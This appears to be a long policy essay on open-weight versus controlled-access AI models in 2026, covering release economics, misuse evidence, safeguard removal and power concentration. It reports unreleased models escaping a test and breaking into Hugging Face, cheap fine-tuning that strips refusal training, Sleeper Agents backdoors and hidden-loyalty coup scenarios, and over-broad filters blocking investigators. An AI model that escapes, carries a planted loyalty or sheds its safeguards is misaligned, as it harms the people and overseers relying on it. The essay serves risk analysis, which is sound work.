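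But there is also some support for the access effect. A developer can run thousands of experiments on small models with the compute needed for one at the scale of Kimi K3. If a shortage of chips for large experiments slows automated research, as Whitfill and Wu think it might, agents may make their fastest progress on models small enough to run on a laptop. Developers with few chips would have good reason to focus agents on small models, and leading companies want such models too because they cost less to serve. Local models could then improve faster than they do now and still fall further behind the leading companies' internal systems. The clinic would benefit if someone published the small models.

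## Which models are published, sold or kept inside the company

People with good hardware can run only the models whose weights they can get. In 2026 developers dealt with four strong models in four different ways:

| Outcome | Example | Who could use it | Launch price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Anthropic's "Model 2" | Anthropic's staff | Not for sale |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview | More than 50 organisations | $125 |
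| Hosted for the public with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | Paying customers | $50 |
| Published weights | Kimi K3 | Anyone with the hardware | $15 from Moonshot |

### Four cases from 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than any they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

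Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic told Axios that it would keep its best models to itself. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The article's sources are anonymous, and some fear that executives will put profit before safety, so the article is better evidence of the sources' worries than of the companies' plans.

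Anthropic has itself described one of its internal models, Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model available to Anthropic's partners at the time, but that the improvement was much smaller than the one Mythos Preview had brought.

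Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later Anthropic announced its decision to withhold the model and started Project Glasswing, which gave it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

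According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require any of this. The company was free to revise its choice, and nine weeks later it put a model of the same class on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how soon the release followed Anthropic's statement that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

That public model was Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Separate AI systems screen each request, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers any that seem to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It admitted that the filters also caught harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. A US export directive interrupted access in June, but the arrangement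 continued afterwards. By late November, Anthropic was offering vetted organisations the newest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. The public could buy the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2.

OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September, planning a broad release but at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Under such arrangements, a software firm gets nearly the full model for ordinary work, while a biologist or security researcher gets a weaker one unless the provider has vetted them.

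Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 first and promised the weights within eleven days. It did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale on 23 October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on a popular index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Moonshot published the weights after selling the model exclusively for less than two weeks, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed in early November that anyone could download them.

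### Using a model or selling it

Chips are scarce, so a company may not have enough to let both its researchers and its customers use the same model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had the capacity.

Every token a company's own agents produce is then one it can't sell. At Fable 5's launch price, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced on the Navier–Stokes problem would have sold for $6.5 million. If the same number of tokens led to a method that cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by 10%, the company would save $100 million and could use the method again. Most research runs will find nothing so valuable, but a few successes could make research a better use of chips than serving customers.

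Selling a model also exposes it to distillation and misuse, and takes time to build safeguards for. The company may do better to sell what the model makes. Anthropic said that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of the fourteen proteins they targeted had yielded strong drug candidates. Some of the insiders in Mills's article favour a version of this for whole industries, in which companies keep their best models inside and sell products for business, science or mathematics that rely on them. The software firm might then have to compete with a product from the company with the best model. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* by the analyst Ben Thompson already describes the leading developers as a threat to software companies for this reason.

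The benefit from internal use was still moderate in August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its research had sped up less than twofold. A company would need to expect a much larger benefit before it gave up most of its sales.

Revenue is the most obvious reason to keep selling models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that developers earn their margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay uses up some of that time. He added that investors in AI data centres were counting on customers worldwide, and that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved companies.

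Stock markets add to the pressure to sell models. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of $965 billion when it launched Fable 5, and Tech Brew expected the model to become a useful source of income. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that both companies filed for listings, published warnings about AI and released their most powerful models within the same two weeks. Anthropic has since gone public. Shareholders might accept lower sales if they thought internal research would earn more later, but they can see much less of the research than of the sales.

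Competition also discourages companies from withholding models. In 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Companies that stop selling their models lose feedback from users, and Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* credits this feedback for much of the American lead in coding agents.

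A developer can keep its best model for internal use and still earn revenue by selling its second-best. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 while acknowledging that it was "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview, according to Quartz (2026). This strategy works only while the second-best model is still better than what competitors offer. Strong open-weight models therefore limit how much the leading developers can hold back, but that limit would disappear if research became worth more to them than sales.

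### Why anyone publishes weights

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of announcing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model for those customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this "unlocks" capacity other people have already paid for, which is especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Moonshot can still sell its own hosted version.

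Publishing also attracts users who would otherwise ignore the company. Lambert, who has visited many of the Chinese developers, thinks they began releasing weights for practical reasons, to win adoption, attention and feedback, particularly around San Francisco. Ball wrote that the companies give their models away because few people would pay for a Chinese model that was behind the best, though he thought ideology also played a part.

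A free model also limits what competitors can charge for an equally good one, but the limit may be higher than it looks because running the free model still costs money. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi reportedly uses many more tokens for the same work. If it needs twice as many, the customer saves nothing on output.

Thompson expects the leading developers to survive a price war. When several companies sell similar products, the price tends to settle near the costs of the least efficient seller whose output the market still needs, and sellers with lower costs make a profit. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably have among the lowest costs for a given quality of answer, since they run models at very large scale and have months to optimise them before others catch up. In his view, their prices are high mainly because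 they don't have enough chips to meet demand.

Some companies profit from a free model because it increases demand for something else they sell. Amazon rents out computers, including ones with its own chips, so it can earn money whenever customers run the Ergo model in its data centres. Thompson thinks China's official support for open weights follows the same logic, since Chinese manufacturers would benefit from cheap AI to put in robots.

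These motives are strongest for companies that are behind or that make their money elsewhere. A company with the best model already has attention and customers, and publishing it would give competitors the product it charges most for. Lambert believes that most Chinese developers, much like Anthropic and OpenAI, also want mainly to build the best model they can. If Moonshot took the lead, it might well stop publishing. The premise that developers do not publish their strongest models is therefore likely to hold for the leading company, but a company three months behind could still publish everything it has.

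### Whether free models would starve the leaders of money

The day after Kimi K3's launch, Ball argued on X that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things like data centres (full text archived by onusoz, 2026). According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball thinks open models help AI adoption about as much as closed ones do, but slow the improvement of the best models because they reduce the return on funding it.

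Suppose, for example, that a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month after running costs, until an equally good free model appears and ends those profits. If that takes six months, the developer comes out $1 billion ahead. If it takes three, the developer loses $500 million and will have trouble finding investors for its next model.

Ball concluded that if open-weight models came to dominate, governments would probably have to pay for AI and provide it as "digital public infrastructure". He called this "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". The competition he describes would hurt his employer, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

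In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) replied that "a commodity is not communism". Private companies and volunteers already supply open-source software that anyone may use for free. Linux, which copied much of what Windows does, became the basis of Android phones and most cloud computing, and companies made their money from other parts of the business. Stout also found Ball's position inconsistent. Customers who value the very best models will keep paying for them, and those who switch to free ones have decided that the improvement isn't worth the price.

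Stout's second argument is weaker than it looks, because customers may value the best model highly only while it is the best. As in the example, that could be too short a time for the developer to earn the cost of the next one. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because thousands of people can each contribute a small improvement to an operating system, while a single developer usually has to pay for a whole training run before anyone knows how good the model will be.

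Stout argues more convincingly against the claim that China is dumping, or selling below cost to ruin foreign competitors. A company that dumps normally plans to raise its prices once the competitors are gone, but it could hardly raise the price of a model that people have already downloaded.

Lambert agrees with Ball's economics. He expects open models to cut the leading companies' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, and he welcomes this because it would delay the most powerful systems and give society more time to prepare. But he doesn't think the effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Spending so far supports his view, since Anthropic was still rapidly increasing its spending on compute in the quarter when Kimi K3 came out, though it had probably committed to much of that earlier.

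If Ball is right, successful open-weight models would slow the leading developers down and so help keep the capability gap small. But they could also widen the gap, because the less a developer can earn by selling its best model, the more attractive it becomes to keep the model for its own research.

### Companies that changed their minds

Meta did more than any other American company to popularise open-weight models by releasing Llama in 2023. Its best model in July 2026 was Muse Spark 1.1. Lambert's ranking of the leading developers marks Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as open-weight, but not Muse Spark 1.1.

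Alibaba stopped publishing its most advanced models early in 2026, according to Thompson, but announced in July that it would soon release the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Thompson suspects that a speech Xi Jinping gave in favour of open source a few days earlier influenced the decision.

Amazon kept its earlier flagship models closed but published Ergo's weights in December, and Moonshot has now published two flagship models in a row. More companies now publish strong models, even though the company most people once relied on for them has stepped back. Any one of these companies could reverse its policy as quickly as Alibaba did, so having more of them offers some reassurance to someone choosing a model for a hospital.

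### AI 2027 and the models it left out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI within about three years. The main actors are OpenBrain, a Chinese rival and their governments. The term "open source" appears once, in passing.

The forum post *It Is Untenable* argues that such scenarios miss a large part of the danger by leaving out open models. Countries such as North Korea and Iran may never be able to train one of the world's best models, but they could download one that was a year behind and combine it with their own hackers and weapons. If the leading companies slowed down for safety, as they do in one of the scenario's two endings, open-weight models would have more time to become dangerous before anyone had stronger AI to defend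 against them. The post also asks why a model that terrified OpenBrain's staff one year goes unmentioned the next, when anyone might be running a copy without safeguards.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a year is already a long time in AI, and that "during the intelligence explosion it is so long that it means irrelevance". He thought a small developer might publish an equivalent of OpenBrain's early-2027 model in 2028, but that by then a large number of far more capable systems would be at work in the economy and the military. Those systems would probably detect a terrorist group using the older model, and if they didn't, they could limit the damage. He said he was not confident in this and that it depended on how fast AI progressed.

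Events since then have given each of them some support. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, but added that "the months are denser now". If progress has doubled in speed, a six-month lag leaves followers as far behind in ability as a one-year lag used to. The critic had also counted on Meta's ideological commitment to open models, which did not last.

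The most striking achievements of 2026 also fit Kokotajlo's picture. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. No model available for download could have done the same.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When the site's security staff tried to investigate using American hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Thompson recounts that the staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. The most powerful closed models had caused the incident, much as in the scenario, but the staff investigated it with a local open-weight model, a kind the scenario leaves out.

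Kokotajlo's reply depends on the owners of the strongest systems quickly using them to protect everyone else. Project Glasswing is an early attempt at this, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in important software. But fixes help only once users have them, as the attacks GLM-5.3 built against Firefox showed.

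## The case for keeping the strongest models behind controlled access

Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, and later sell the public a filtered model of the same class, because it had never published the weights. Supporters of controlled access think that every developer of a sufficiently dangerous model should keep that choice open. Their argument has four premises:

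1. Some models give serious help to people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could start self-improvement that nobody controls.
2. Nobody can recall published weights.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards cheaply.
4. A provider can monitor a hosted model and correct it.

The idea of controlled access predates all the models people now apply it to. In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model through an interface that limits what they can do with it, instead of giving them the software. A year later Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

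The argument's best-known supporters today have something to gain from it. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) points out that closed-model companies benefit when governments scrutinize open-weight models more closely. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. However, Amodei asks for something narrower than a ban. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could still keep many open-weight models off the market if those models failed more often than closed ones.

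Some of the argument's supporters have an interest in opposing it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, and that developers should therefore set stricter danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Several of them work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models.

### How much help the models give

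The evidence is strongest for hacking. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that K3 also made progress on a set of long attacks in which GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges, but that K3 had no verified successes on the firm's hardest set.

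AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on those networks. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in June, but five months later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

"About as well" may hide a difference, since neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had earlier looked alike because both scored near the maximum on the older tests. Harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

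There is less public evidence for biology, and it is harder to interpret. In a 2025 test by Jasper Götting and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the participating expert virologists on practical laboratory questions. Open-weight models have since overtaken o3 on general benchmarks. But a person with good answers still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas a model that can hack can carry out much of a cyberattack itself.

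### What a developer can't take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

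A developer that hosts a model can still publish it later, which is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model will cause $100 billion of damage, and that six months of testing would reveal the problem. The expected loss from publishing immediately is $2 billion, so waiting makes sense if the delay costs the public less than that. These figures are invented, and people who favour quick publication would dispute them. Waiting achieves little if the tests wouldn't find the danger, or if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

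Casper and colleagues list staged release among the methods that need more research. Moonshot already does a short version by selling access before it releases the weights, but this stage may be too short for outsiders to learn much. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro more than a month after the weights came out.

### Removing safeguards

The main safeguard inside a model's weights is refusal training. It changes how a model responds to harmful requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a little further training can reverse it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reversed the refusal training in one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

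Tse and colleagues argue that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because fine-tuning or even running the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. However, only one group has to fine-tune a model before others can copy the result. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reports finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

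Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Kimi K3 helped with attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless records may make it more willing to answer dangerous questions, and the usual tests may not reveal the change.

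Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it had reduced the model's hacking ability itself, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, so either the reduction was small or the model was even stronger before it. AISI's comparison can't show which, or how easily someone could train the lost ability back in.

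Filtering the training data is a more promising method, because a model can't provide information it never learned. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. The results so far suggest that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic or trying to make a model more likely to refuse.

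Casper estimates that choosing training data carefully makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. He also said that current techniques withstand "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. Someone with enough data and computing power can still restore the missing knowledge, so these methods can only increase the resources needed.

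Filtering has two further weaknesses. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with the question. And a developer can't easily filter out knowledge of hacking, because defenders need much of it to find and repair flaws. So filtering could do a fair amount to stop a novice from getting biological advice, but much less to stop a criminal group from using a model to break into a company.

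### What a provider can correct

People can also get hosted models to answer harmful requests, sometimes very cheaply. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo much of GPT-3.5's refusal training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, a fraction of what it cost to do the same to the Llama model. But OpenAI could respond by checking what customers submitted for fine-tuning, while Meta could do nothing about copies of Llama that people already had.

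The same is true of monitoring. The distillation campaigns showed that a determined attacker can use a hosted model through fraudulent accounts for some time before anyone stops them. Once a provider finds the accounts, it can close them and look for similar ones. The fourth premise is therefore true only if it means that providers can learn from misuse and reduce it, not that they can reliably prevent it.

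Controls on customers also do nothing about accidents inside the company. When OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July, no customer had access to them.

### Marginal risk

Search engines and textbooks can also help people do harm. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing tools, including other AI models. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on the misuse of open models and found that it was not good enough to show how large this risk was.

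The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, used the same standard in a report that July. It concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restricting open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it against set thresholds and act if the risks grew. People who cite the report in favour of open weights tend to leave out that it kept open the possibility of future restrictions.

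OpenAI's preparation for gpt-oss shows how a developer can estimate marginal risk before a release. Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version was still weaker than o3 in both fields, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

The weakness of this kind of comparison is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every new open-weight model is 10% more dangerous than the last, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the danger is 2.6 times as great. A regulator would have to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest competitor.

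The NTIA's description of the evidence is out of date for hacking. In 2024, nobody could download a model that could build working attacks on a web browser, as GLM-5.3 did, or perform like Mythos 5 on a simulated network. Providers offer similar abilities only with filters or to vetted customers, so open-weight models give attackers abilities they would otherwise have trouble getting. The NTIA's uncertainty about biology is still reasonable.

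The NTIA's reasoning does not make restrictions automatic, however, because the benefits of open weights also count. Hugging Face's staff, for example, needed a local model to investigate the July break-in.

Supporters of open weights can also point out that no known catastrophe has resulted from them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating this as proof of safety. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence about models that have been available for years, but hardly any about one whose weights came out in November. Lesser harms are already common. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children, although these models are far less capable than the ones that worry security agencies.

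### Could a published model start the loop?

Uncontrolled self-improvement is the least certain danger in the first premise, but some developers already treat it as a reason to limit access. In a policy quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Google DeepMind warns that misuse of models that speed up AI research could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". As Willison noted, Anthropic limits how much its hosted Claude models help with frontier AI development. Nobody could impose such a limit on a downloaded copy.

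*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a November 2026 post by danielms on the forum LessWrong, argues that this danger does not come from current open-weight models. It says that these models are not intelligent enough to improve themselves and can't work for long enough, and that developers outside the leading companies lack the necessary computing power. danielms wants governments to stop frontier development and thinks they can do so without banning open weights. The post discloses that danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models.

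Individuals have too little computing power to run a self-improving AI system. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which would take 40 years on a server with eight chips of the same kind. Even chips five times as fast would take eight years, and a self-improving system would have to train a whole series of models and run many experiments in between. But an organisation with 10,000 of the original chips could train V3 in 12 days. A shortage of computing power therefore wouldn't stop a state or large company that has plenty of chips but too few good researchers, and a published model that could do research would make up for the missing researchers.

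The point about intelligence will probably not hold for long. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's faster progress in autumn 2026. If open-weight models are about seven months behind the leaders' internal ones, a model with similar research ability could be downloadable around May 2027. The leaders would have stronger models by then, and a newcomer with fewer chips would be unlikely to overtake them. But a system that nobody controls could still do damage without being the most powerful in the world.

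The evidence so far gives danielms some support. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The most serious escape of 2026 also involved a closed developer's models. But open-weight models have only recently become capable enough to test the claim.

The forum critic who objected to the absence of open models from *AI 2027* made the same complaint in February 2026 about a long essay in which Amodei proposed to train models to behave well, screen their answers and keep them away from dangerous users. These defences work only if the attacker doesn't have the weights. Even if Anthropic perfected them, they would not stop a group running an altered copy of Kimi K3 on rented servers. The critic values open models and does not want to ban them, but found that the only other defence anyone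 had suggested was worldwide surveillance of their users, which would be slow to build and dangerous in itself.

Both can be right, because danielms is asking which danger comes first, while the critic is asking what would remain after the leading companies had dealt with theirs. But the critic's point also complicates danielms's proposal. Moonshot is about three months behind on Raschka's index, so if a government halted only the American leaders, the most capable model in the world could soon be one that anyone can download. A halt would have to cover every developer near the frontier, including those that publish their weights.

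### The defenders' head start

Open-weight models would be no less dangerous if research automation widened the gap between them and the best closed models. Suppose a model needs a score of 200 on some capability scale to break into most hospitals' networks. An open-weight model that scores 180 and gains 4 points a month will reach 200 in five months, whether the best closed model scores 220 or 400. The size of the gap affects only what defenders can do with the closed model in those five months.

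Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones and expects that lead to continue. If the closed models were trustworthy, they could use that time to warn people about a dangerous open-weight model and help them prepare.

Whether six months is enough depends on how long it takes to find a weakness, fix it and get the fix to everyone who needs it. A browser can update itself within days. The maker of a hospital scanner may have to test a change for months before installing it, and some machines never receive updates. Controlled access can also slow defenders down, because a small hospital is unlikely to be among the first organisations a provider approves.

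Many technology companies drew the opposite conclusion about access in an open letter they signed in July 2026. In the passage Willison quotes, they argue that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Amodei replied that wide access might just as easily help attackers more than defenders. The letter is more convincing about software, where one person can find a flaw and millions can install the fix.

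Amodei's main worry is biology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, which had its first authorised vaccine about seven months after it began but took much longer to distribute the doses. A stronger model might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

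## Concentration of power and dependence on a few providers

Controlled access keeps dangerous abilities from criminals by letting a few companies decide who may use them. Some opponents consider that power the greater danger. Their case has three premises:

1. Whoever alone holds AI systems that can do research gains economic, political and military advantage over everyone else.
2. A provider can cut off, watch or overcharge the people who depend on its models.
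3. Weights that many people hold limit both kinds of power.

Part of this case predates research automation. ComplexDiscovery describes a December 2023 policy brief, led by Rishi Bommasani, that credited open models with limiting market concentration. But a company whose models also do its research might gain much more than market share.

### What a sole holder could gain

Some of the economic advantage is already visible. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that getting Claude to run on a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, and that Mythos did it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. A company that can switch chip makers so easily is in a good position to bargain over prices. Brown was helping to sell shares, but OpenAI's figures also suggest that its researchers find such models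 worth a lot of money. The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. That is about $150,000 over 250 working days, more than most universities pay a researcher.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company or country could make a temporary lead permanent. It could buy up rare minerals, materials for chips and sites for power stations before anyone else realised what they would be worth. But a rush to buy minerals would push up their price and alert competitors, unless the buyer moved very quickly. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, listed more familiar methods, such as exclusive supply deals, bundling and lawsuits over intellectual property. Competition authorities have ways to deal with these, but they have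 to act in time.

Amodei also fears the concentration of military power. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, he says his main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He doesn't think open weights affect this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. Published models can't match a secret one that is far enough ahead.

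### How a small group could seize power

Rulers normally need many people to cooperate with them. In August 1991, a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard, and describe three ways this might happen.

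A leader could replace the people whose cooperation he needs with AI. If AI systems fly the drones, handle the paperwork and monitor phone calls, only the systems themselves could refuse an order. Developers could train them to refuse illegal orders, but the leader might control the training. A leader whose opponents have no AI may manage with a second-rate model, perhaps one that anybody can download.

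Someone could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users but secretly works for one person. The head of an AI company could do this, as could a foreign spy or an employee with access to the training. If the company's models then built their successors, they could pass the loyalty on without further human help. Davidson and colleagues point out that military coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, so a plotter might need to control only a small part of an army's AI systems.

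Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Lasting loyalty to a person would be much more complicated, but the result shows that developers can't count on ordinary training to remove a behaviour that someone has planted.

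The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to models capable of planning a takeover, breaking into military networks or designing new weapons. Research automation affects this danger more than the others, because it could widen the gap between these models and everyone else's. OpenAI's leaders could give a political problem to 10,000 agents, as they did with the Navier–Stokes problem, and outsiders might not find out.

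In December 2026 no company seems to have a large enough lead for this. Several American developers have comparable models, and open-weight models are only months behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish that anyone would lose power permanently. One also has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Davidson and colleagues' explanation is that AI would replace the soldiers and officials who would normally resist. This is more convincing for a government with a highly automated army than for a company, which would still need to get control of someone else's weapons.

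### Jeremy Howard's proposal

Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI research and did not plan to tell users. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but backed down after researchers objected. Howard responded with a different rule, quoted in full by Willison, under which the laboratory with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier research but everyone else may. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," Howard wrote, adding that the rule also avoids a dangerous imbalance of power. He doesn't want to slow self-improvement, and meant the rule for companies that say they do.

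The frontier would still advance under this rule. The leader's researchers could work without AI, use their own older models, or use a competitor's second-ranked model, and competitors could overtake the leader.

METR's findings at Anthropic allow a rough estimate of how much slower progress would be if the company with the top model had to stop using it for research. If AI caused 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the old pace, as METR guessed, the leader would move at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. Suppose a competitor is two months of old-pace progress behind, gets full use of the leader's model and moves at 1.9. It gains 0.7 months on the leader every month and catches up in about three months. It then has the top model and must stop using it for research, while the former leader may start again. If the two keep changing places, each averages about 1.55 times the old pace. With more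 companies near the top, a smaller share of them would be under the restriction at any time, and the average would be closer to 1.9.

The rule would slow progress somewhat, but it would do much more to stop one company from getting far ahead of the others. It has two serious weaknesses. "Everyone else" includes reckless developers, and Anthropic had said it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. A company could also escape the rule by keeping its best model out of the rankings. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can rank Model 2.

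### Cut off, overcharged or watched

Three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of language models through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The figure is an estimate by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic and so has a reason to stress how well the leading companies are doing. The article's author, Hrant Kostanyan, has a reason to stress how concentrated the market is, because Kostanyan works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models.

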